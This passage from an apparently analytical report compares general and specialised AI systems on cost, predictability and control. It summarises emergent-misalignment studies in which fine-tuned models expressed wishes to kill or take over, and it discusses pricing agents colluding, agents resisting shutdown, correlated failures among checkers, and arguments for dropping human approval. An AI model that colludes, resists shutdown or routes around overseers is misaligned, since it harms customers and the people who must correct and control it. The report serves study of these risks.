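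$$p(t, q) = \omega f(q) - \delta t$$

per token, where $f$ rises with quality and $\omega$ and $\delta$ are positive constants. Quality raises the price because a better model is useful for more tasks. If this is right, a broader model both spreads its training cost over more sales and earns more from each one. The relationship is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theory, not a measurement.

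The number of suppliers that can survive depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. If suppliers together earn $12 billion a year above their running costs, and each must spend $2 billion a year to keep its model competitive, the market can support six. If earnings then double while the cost of competing triples, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. They see this as a growing push towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. But the market has been growing too, and they don't claim to know whether it or training costs will grow faster.

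So far, competition has been fierce. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs. Demirer and colleagues also found frequent turnover among the leading models. The market could still become concentrated later, as many online platform markets went through years of losses and competition before one or two firms came to dominate.

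Korinek and Vipra identify several forces that could also reduce competition. Users tend to stay with a product they know, and their data can help improve it. A developer with the best model can also use it to build the next one faster and pull further ahead. OpenAI's many users and early lead didn't stop others from catching up with GPT-4, so the use of models to build better ones is probably the most serious of these threats.

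High training costs favour a few suppliers of base models, but other companies can still sell specialised models built on top of them. Adapting a base model can be cheap because its developer has already paid for the initial training. For example, the programming company Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

### Sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it

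A company can also use a small model for easy requests and a large one for the rest. Suppose the small model tries every request first, and a program checks the answer and passes failures to the general model. If a share $q$ of requests fails, the average cost is $s + qg$, apart from the cost of checking. This is cheaper than using the general model for everything as long as

$$q < 1 - \frac{s}{g}.$$

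In the email example, the arrangement saves money even if the small model fails almost 90% of the time. After the general model's price falls to 0.4 cents, it saves money only if fewer than half the attempts fail. The arrangement also needs a reliable check on the small model's answers, because if the program accepts a plausible wrong answer, it never sends the request to the general model.

*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default for most work by agents and large ones only for the hardest cases. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA make the best-known argument for this in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They point out that an agent often calls its language model for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as filling in a form that another program will read. Knowledge of unrelated subjects such as poetry doesn't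 help with that, and a small model trained on that one form may make fewer formatting mistakes.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" reports that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that adapting it takes a few hours on a graphics chip. The agent can produce the training data as it works. Its owner records the large model's answers, removes private information, groups similar requests and trains a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. This makes $F$ much smaller, although the owner still has to pay engineers to do the work and test the result.

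The NVIDIA researchers estimate that small models could handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests in three existing agent systems, but they didn't test this by replacing the models. Even if the estimates are right, the savings depend on how much those requests currently cost. Moving 60% of requests to a model that costs a tenth as much cuts the bill by 54% if all requests cost the same. If the moved requests are mostly short and account for only 20% of the bill, the bill falls by 18%.

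The researchers also take seriously the objection that a specialist's computers may stand idle. Suppose a server costs $3 an hour and can sort 3,000 emails in that time. If it runs at half capacity, each email costs 0.2 cents to sort. If it runs at a twentieth, each costs 2 cents, as much as with the general model before its price fell. A general supplier can fill its servers with requests from thousands of customers, many of whom are busy at different times. The researchers think better scheduling software will reduce this advantage, but they admit the question is open.

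NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the answer, since the paper recommends some of the company's small models and its software for running them. But NVIDIA also sells the chips that large models run on, so it can make money either way.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

Cursor tested another way to mix models in July 2026. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a swarm in which planner agents divide a goal into small pieces and worker agents carry them out. No agent both plans and writes code, so each can devote its context window to one job.

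Cursor gave the swarm the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it write the whole program in the programming language Rust. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then tested the results with millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. Cursor tried four combinations of models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the two middle costs in the table; Lin's post shows them only in a chart.

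| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the four versions passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and all eventually passed the whole suite. In the cheapest run, the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost. The workers in that run cost $411, compared with $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run. Lin concludes that a large job needs frontier intelligence at only a few moments, such as when planners divide up the goal and make the main design decisions.

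The Decoder's own figures don't support its claim that the price of tokens explains almost all of the difference in the workers' bills. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. If workers accounted for about the same share of tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used nearly six times as many tokens, at about four times the price per token. A company that compared only prices would have missed the larger factor, which was the number of tokens used.

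The two runs with Composer 2.5 as the worker show the same problem. Fable 5 costs roughly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used far fewer tokens to plan, so planning cost slightly less. Its workers needed several times as many tokens to finish, perhaps because its instructions left more for them to work out, and the whole run cost two thirds more.

The test is weaker evidence for expensive planners than it seems. Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work for less than the Fable mix and only 44% more than the Opus mix. Cursor didn't report a run in which Composer 2.5 did both, so a team made up only of cheap models might have done just as well. The most direct comparison is with Opus 4.8 on its own, which cost $5,153, almost four times as much as Opus with cheap workers, but Cursor graded that run only informally and drew no conclusion about its quality. Cursor reported only one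 result for each combination, so some of the differences may be luck.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results. It makes Composer 2.5, and its new owner is SpaceX, run by Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok. SQLite's precise 835-page manual also left the planners with much less to decide than a typical customer would. A shop owner who wants "a better stock system" has no such manual, and building the wrong system saves no money even if a swarm builds it cheaply.

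### What usage data show

Small open models have been losing share to larger ones, despite their apparent cost advantage, according to the largest public dataset. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, with most of the data ending in November 2025. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had about a third of the tokens by late 2025, but within that group the share of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters had been falling. Reasoning models had gone from almost nothing to more than half of all tokens within the year.

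These figures leave out models that companies run on their own computers, and small models are the easiest to run that way. Aubakirova and colleagues concede that total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post by Mozilla.ai, also criticises the figures for this omission and suggests that many small models do narrow jobs such as translation on people's own devices. The post promotes Mozilla.ai's own tool for tracking such use but gives no figures for it.

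Counting tokens also gives more weight to work that involves longer requests. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. Requests about code often contain over 20,000 tokens, while the average request contains about 6,000, so programming's share of requests must be smaller than its share of tokens.

Shares of spending can differ greatly from shares of tokens. In a 2025 article, Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If open models had 30% of the tokens and each token cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, they would receive only about 4% of the money. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog post by whoisnnamdi, quotes the study's finding that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30% despite the discount, and argues that buyers must therefore care about far more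 than measured intelligence.

Buyers seem to want different models for different jobs. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds signs on OpenRouter that models are horizontally differentiated, meaning that customers disagree about which is best even at the same price. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, total use grew without an obvious loss for other models. This differentiation makes it easier for several suppliers of general-purpose models to survive.

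But a typical firm doesn't yet run a carefully chosen mixture. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing number of firms used several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one. They think firms were mainly trying out alternatives. Firms may rely on one model partly because getting any AI system to work within a business is expensive. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, names large fixed costs as the main influence on firms' decisions to automate. A firm that has just paid to connect and test one model has little reason to pay for the same work again to save a fraction of a cent per request.

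Demirer and colleagues' data come from developers and firms that connect their own software to a model, so they leave out what people type into ChatGPT and similar apps. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may switch more than others do. None of these sources covers fraud detectors, weather models and other specialised systems that don't work with language. The data are good evidence that developers who buy language models prefer capable general ones, but they can't show the share of all AI work that specialised systems do.

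### When firms' agents will trade

A company that wants a specialist's work can also buy it from another firm's agent, one job at a time. Ronald Coase, an economist, asked in 1937 why firms do so much work themselves when they could buy it from others. His answer was that buying has transaction costs on top of the price, much like the extra costs of delegating a task to another agent. If an outside agent charges $p$, the transaction costs are $t$, and the company's own general system can do the job for $b$, buying makes sense when

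$$p + t < b.$$

Suppose a travel company needs to translate a customer's complaint. Its general system can do this for 3 cents, and an outside translation agent charges 1 cent. The company will use the outside agent only if finding it, processing the payment and checking its work add less than 2 cents. The translator's break-even point is different because it can spread the cost of building a specialist system over many customers, each with too little work to justify building their own.

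Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to lower transaction costs because software can search, negotiate and communicate cheaply. Companies might then buy more from each other, though cheaper general models reduce the gain from buying, just as better ones reduce the gain from delegating.

Shahidi and colleagues also warn of new problems, including congestion and prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare. When sending a request takes almost no effort, the travel company's agent might ask ten thousand hotels for a quote. Each hotel would then have to work out which of its many requests came from serious customers.

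A single supplier can avoid some of these costs. If a general model's owner and a translation firm each add 50% to their costs, the customer pays $2.25 for a service that costs $1 to provide. A company that does both and adds 50% once can charge $1.50. Korinek and Vipra mention this saving and better control over quality as advantages of combining firms. They also warn that a supplier that controls the underlying model could shut out rivals that depend on it.

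Trade is much safer when the other firm has something that a better model can't replace, such as the repair company's private records or a hotel's rooms. The travel company has to deal with the hotel however well its own system translates, because the hotel owns the rooms and is responsible if a guest arrives and finds one taken. The travel company will therefore probably buy one general system for its translations, letters and planning, and that system will spend much of its time negotiating with the agents of hotels and airlines.

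## Judging how far each architecture's behaviour can be predicted

A travel company that lets an AI system write to customers and bargain with hotels' agents has to predict what the system can do, such as read a contract in Portuguese. The company also has to predict what the system will do in ordinary use, since a system that can offer refunds may offer them to people who aren't entitled to any. Finally, it needs to know how the system will fail. A fluent translation with the wrong date may leave a family without a room, while a garbled one does little harm because everyone notices it.

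### Specialists with a fixed range

A specialised system is easiest to predict when its inputs and outputs have a fixed range. Suppose a program decides on loan applications using ten questions with four possible answers each. The bank can run all $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible applications through the program. A general model that reads letters of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could face $10^{500}$ different letters, which is too many to test.

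Limiting the outputs helps just as much. If the program can only approve an application, refuse it or pass it to an employee, it may refuse the wrong person, but it can't insult her or send her records to a stranger. The bank knows every possible output, and a full table of the program's decisions shows which one each application will get.

The table doesn't show whether the decisions are good, and that can change while the program stays the same. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If a share $f$ of all payments is fraudulent, the share of its alarms that are real is

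$$\frac{0.9f}{0.9f + 0.01(1-f)}.$$

When one payment in 100 is fraudulent, about 48% of the detector's alarms are real. If fraud falls to one payment in 1,000, only about 8% are real, though the detector works as before.

A new kind of fraud does more damage, because the detector may catch less than the usual 90% of it. The detector can't use a police warning about the new trick, and it still returns a score for every payment. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches, failed in a similar way. By early 2013 its estimate of visits to American doctors for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Owners of such systems usually know that a failure will be a wrong number, but they don't know when the failures will start.

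### Specialists made from general models

Many specialised products contain a general model fine-tuned on narrow data. A model tuned to handle insurance claims, for example, can still discuss politics or write code unless the software around it prevents this, and the tuning can also change how it behaves on those subjects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. On questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model sometimes gave answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, while a version tuned on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team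 picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer figure is the 6% rate on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Training on incorrect advice can cause emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model tuned on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so the model didn't need to see examples written by a malicious author.

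Training on bad advice often produces higher rates of misaligned answers than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three tuned models on 168 questions from outside their training fields. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after sports advice and 34.5% after financial advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 0 to 40.7%. These studies used different questions and graders, so the exact order of their results means little.

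Some models hardly react at all. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both of their training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight smaller open models on each of 13 narrow datasets. For every kind of bad behaviour, they measured how much of the remaining room for deterioration the tuning used up:

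$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over all datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a loss of ability, since its results on ordinary tests also fell by almost seven points. Qwen's may reflect the tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual design untouched.

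The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in the second, too, insecure code produced no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, while several kinds of bad advice did. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) help to explain this difference in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. When they kept the content of the training data but changed its format, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, and advice had a stronger effect than code. The role of model size is still unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein found an even closer link with size after medical training, whereas Domingues and colleagues saw no clear pattern among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

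Li and colleagues argue that how harmful a tuned model's answers will be is predictable. They used the untuned model's internal activity to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. The closer a question was, the more harmful the tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated the correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, so a prediction about any single question would be less reliable.

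Li and colleagues also reject the popular explanation that tuning turns the model into an evil character. Wang and colleagues had found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they named a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. But when Li and colleagues took the equivalent pattern from a model tuned on insecure code and removed it from one tuned on bad medical advice, the second model became worse. If the cause of emergent misalignment differs between datasets, developers can't check every tuned model for the same pattern and have to look for a new one each time.

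A company that tunes a model on correct data faces less risk. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models tuned on good answers to the same questions hardly changed. The greater risk is that bad answers get into the data by accident, for example from an archive of old letters to customers. Stopping training early can help. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, they could have stopped before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill they were training.

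The damage may also be reversible. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and the model then seemed to resist further bad training. But they later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but their result is a good reason to check that a repair lasts.

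Predicting the problem from the data before training would be better still. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets up more than 5,000 such predictions across 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. It measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match what it does in open conversation. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time. The best method combined an AI system's reading of the data with statistics on how often each behaviour had emerged in other models, and it was right 69.7% of the time.

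That accuracy is too low for the method to be used alone. The behaviour emerged in about 22% of cases. If the method is right 70% of the time, both when the behaviour will emerge and when it won't, then out of 100 planned training runs it correctly flags about 15, misses about 7 and wrongly flags about 23, so about three in five of its warnings are false.

A narrow output range is a more dependable safeguard. If a company tunes a general model to sort emails, a simple program can discard any output except the names of its twelve departments, so the worst the model can do is send emails to the wrong department. A model that writes the replies has no such limit. The company also needs to test for more than one kind of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than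 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

### Average ability and particular gaps

Nobody can list everything a general model can do, but its average performance is fairly predictable. As developers add computing power and data, the model's error in predicting the next token of unseen text, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve. Developers can therefore use small models to estimate the loss of larger ones.

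Particular abilities are harder to forecast from the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or followed no trend. Even the smooth trends could depend on experimental details. Scores on one common-sense test rose steadily in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

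Gradual improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. If a task takes ten steps and the model has to get all of them right, a model with accuracy $p$ on each step completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. It succeeds less than 1% of the time at 60% accuracy per step, about 11% at 80% and about 60% at 95%. A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress. Lourie and colleagues note that a better choice of measure removes some of these jumps but not all.

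A model's average score across many tests is easier to forecast than its score on any one test, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. If the forecasts for 46 tests are each off by about 10 points, in unrelated directions, the forecast of the average is off by only about $10/\sqrt{46} \approx 1.5$ points. Earlier work reviewed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found predictable totals and noisy results on individual tasks.

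Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which is why a single index of general ability works reasonably well. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 tests, with 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. But at a correlation of 0.73, a model's rank on one test accounts for only about half of the variation in its rank on another ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$). The rest includes the gaps that worry a buyer. Tomašev and colleagues observe that models may reason at PhD level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one.

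Forecasts of the average can also go wrong when developers change how they build models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that the loss tracks ability well across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the training data stay the same. But companies use different data from one another, and each changes its own over time. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated that the best models of 2025 could complete tasks up to about two and a half hours long with a 50% success rate, and that this task length was doubling roughly every six months. On that trend, the length would have reached about four and a half hours by May 2026, when METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The two methods use different tasks, which probably explains some of the gap, but a company that relied on the *BRIDGE* trend would have been poorly prepared.

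Forecasts also depend on how reliable a model must be. When *BRIDGE* raised the standard from 50% success to 80%, even the newest models it tested were mostly limited to tasks of less than an hour. A forecast based on 50% success is therefore of little use to a company that needs models to succeed nearly every time.

All these forecasts are about ability, so they can't show whether the travel company's model will offer unauthorised refunds. That depends on the model's training, its instructions and what customers write, so the company has to test for it. If it samples 1,000 conversations and finds no unauthorised refunds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 in every 100,000 conversations. This estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones.

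A general model's failures are also harder to anticipate than a loan program's. It can state a false rule, leave out a condition or carry out the wrong action, and its prose is often as fluent as when it is right. Its breadth gives it one advantage over a fraud detector when conditions change, because an employee can describe a new trick in the prompt. But the company then has to test the model again, because the new instructions may change its other decisions.

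### Why tests of the parts aren't enough

Suppose 1,000 delivery vans each have an agent that chooses the route. A tester tells each agent separately that the main road takes 20 minutes and the side road 25, and every agent correctly chooses the main road. The next morning they all read the same traffic report and choose the main road. That would be the right choice for a single van, but together the vans cause a traffic jam and the main road takes an hour.

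To find such problems, the tester has to examine the agents together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Among $n$ agents there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs, so 1,200 agents form 719,400. At one minute per pair, testing them one after another would take about 500 days. There are also more than 287 million possible groups of three.

These totals exaggerate the difficulty if the agents are copies of one model, because a tester can then learn a lot about the other pairs from testing one. A central orchestrator also reduces the number of direct links from 719,400 to 1,200, and Kim and colleagues estimate that centralised teams amplify errors less than independent ones. But copies soon have different histories, and two agents that work well together may stop doing so after one of them reads a misleading message.

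The best-known classification of what can go wrong comes from a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises the report's three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way, as the vans did. In conflict, their aims differ, as when travel agents reserve far more rooms than they need to keep them from rivals. In collusion, agents cooperate against someone else's interests. For example, hotels' pricing agents might learn that prices stay high if none of them undercuts the others, even if no hotel asked them to do this.

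The report also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

| Risk factor | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent knows about a fault that the buyer's agent can't see |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads to all the agents that rely on it |
| Selection pressures | Companies keep the agents that win deals, including those that win by bluffing |
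| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents react to each other's sales until prices collapse |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents miss a good deal because neither can rely on the other's promise |
| Emergent agency | A group pursues an aim that no member has alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker splits a forbidden job into parts that each look harmless |

Experiments have shown how a group can acquire behaviour that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired language-model agents in groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair chose a name from a shared list, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Even so, whole groups settled on a single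 name.

Some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that half the agents start with name A and half with name B. After a mismatch, an agent using B switches to A 30% of the time, and an agent using A switches to B 20% of the time. If $x$ is the share of agents using A, the expected change in $x$ is proportional to

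$$x(1-x)(0.3 - 0.2),$$

which is positive until everyone uses A. A tester who asked each agent for its first choice would find an even split and expect either name to win. The bias appears only in how agents respond to one another.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name from the rest of the group. When there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name, though the number needed varied between models. A company could therefore test each of its agents, find nothing wrong, and still see their behaviour change after a minority of outside agents joined the network.

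Choosing a name is much simpler than negotiating a contract, so these experiments don't show how often harmful conventions will form in real markets. But the outcome was hard to predict from single agents and fairly regular from group to group, which suggests that a company can learn a lot by running a trial group of agents before connecting them to real customers.

### Errors that agents share

Large groups would be easier to predict if their members' mistakes cancelled out. Suppose $n$ agents each estimate the value of a house. Their errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average error is

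$$\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The $n\sigma^2$ comes from the agents' individual errors, and the rest comes from the correlation between each pair's errors. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and averaging a hundred agents leaves 1% of the variance of a single agent. If $\rho$ is 0.3, it leaves about 31%. With a typical error of $20,000 per agent, the average is off by about $2,000 in the independent case and $11,000 in the correlated one. Adding more correlated agents hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below 30%, and even a million of them would be only slightly more accurate than three independent agents.

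Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Two related models from Meta did so on 97% of these questions. Models from Google and the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although neither company has disclosed any connection between the models. These pairs are extreme, but substantial agreement was common, and it was stronger between more accurate models.

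In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall, though weak models can also make a vote less accurate when every model's vote counts equally.

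For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, which the paper takes as a sign that the group knew the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random on a test with four options per question, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors also weaken systems in which one agent checks another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, but point out that these work well only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, they do so

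$$0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 3.7\%$$

of the time, nearly four times as often.

A company that wants a reliable average may therefore do better with a mixed group than with the most accurate models. Five similar agents with a typical error of $10,000 and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors produce an average that is typically off by about $8,200. If the five agents are more varied, with a typical error of $12,000 and a correlation of 0.2, their average is typically off by about $7,200. Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee such variety, as the models from Google and Writer show, so the company should compare the agents' mistakes on its own past cases before it relies on their average.

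## Judging how each architecture can be tested, stopped and held to account

A travel company that carefully compares its agents' past mistakes will still be surprised by new ones, so it needs other protections. It can test a system before using it, limit what the system may do, stop it when something goes wrong, and make sure somebody pays for the damage. Each architecture makes some of these protections easier and others harder.

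### Services with fixed limits

A loan program with a fixed form and three possible decisions does well on all four counts. The bank can test it completely, and it has no permissions beyond making those decisions. Employees can switch it off and decide the applications themselves, and the bank is clearly responsible.

Drexler thinks far more capable systems could keep most of these advantages if each had a bounded task. In slides for a talk, Drexler (2019) contrasts AGI agents, which by default seek resources and autonomy, with AI services, which by default aim to complete a task. He says stronger optimisation makes agents more powerful and general, but services more effective and focused.

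Many safety researchers, including Bostrom, expect a highly intelligent agent to seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that pursuing these aims would make an AI service worse at its job, because the service has to finish within fixed limits on time and computing power. For example, a translation system that gets ten seconds and one processor for each document would only lose time if it tried to take over a second computer.

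A service can work without continuing to learn, so customers can use exactly the version that passed the tests. This protection is weaker for today's agents, because a message an agent reads one day can change what it does the next.

Drexler expects the organisations that use bounded services, and any AI agents that do, to keep pursuing money and power. He also warns that these services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he doesn't claim that they would make the world safe.

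### General systems that only answer questions

A broad system can still have very few permissions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes such a system, called "Scientist AI". It would form theories that explain data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would have no goals and take no actions, so it could answer detailed questions about banking without being able to move money.

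They also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate were too high. Choosing the limit is harder than it looks, because small risks add up. If every permitted action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million actions is

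$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 63\%.$$

A limit that is strict enough for one assistant may therefore be far too loose for a swarm.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AlphaFold is highly capable at one task but has no autonomy, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road. Aguirre would keep building such tools and prohibit systems that score highly on all three. He proposes to enforce this partly by capping computation at $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running one.

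His test is easy to apply to a single agent but harder for a network. A broad model that only answers questions and a narrow program that only makes payments could each pass, yet somebody could connect them so that the answers trigger the payments. To prevent this, a regulator has to examine the connections as well as the components.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Connecting them may also be profitable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between tools and agents. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and describes it to the user, while an agent goes on to take that action itself. Karnofsky thought a tool could be almost as useful as an agent and much safer, because the user still decides what to do.

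Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement won't last. A person who has to approve each action limits how fast the whole process can go. If approval takes a share $h$ of the time and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast program would only double the firm's speed. A competitor that removes the overseer has no such limit. The overseer may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human players at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 games increasingly turned on human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

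Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own experiments or look up a missing fact will learn more from the same effort than one that has to work with whatever it receives. An agent can also always choose just to answer questions, as a tool does, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool may itself recommend the change. If its owner asks for the best plan and the tool is one of the owner's most capable resources, the best plan may be to let the tool act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers want this.

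Critics reply that the argument treats very different kinds of action as one. Many of Gwern's examples are actions inside the system, such as deciding which part of a picture to examine closely or which examples to train on. A developer can allow those without giving the system control of anything outside it, such as a bank account. Critics also point out that models have gained most of their intelligence by learning to predict fixed collections of data, which requires no goals in the outside world. A developer can add a thin layer that acts on the model's predictions, and restrict only that layer.

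There are also many arrangements between advice and full autonomy. Suppose a travel-booking agent's job takes 100 steps of one second each, and a person needs a minute to approve a step. If the person approves every step, the job takes about 102 minutes instead of less than two. If only the two steps that spend money need approval, it takes under four minutes. Trading firms already do something similar by letting programs buy and sell without approval, but only within strict limits.

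Gwern has been right about the direction of the market, since developers now sell agents for tasks ranging from programming to booking holidays. But the argument is about what buyers want when nothing else stops them, and Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow adoption. The replies show only that companies can restrict their agents while giving up much less than the choice between tool and agent suggests, not that they will.

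### One system that everyone uses

A single general-purpose model is easier to test than many separate systems because testers can put all their effort into it. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that takes 200 hours to find on average, and that testers are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they miss it in $h$ hours of testing is $e^{-h/200}$. If they spend a thousand hours on one model, there is a 0.7% chance that it goes into use with its flaw. If they split the thousand hours equally among ten different models with one such flaw each, they have a 61% chance of missing each flaw, so about six of the ten models will go into use with a flaw.

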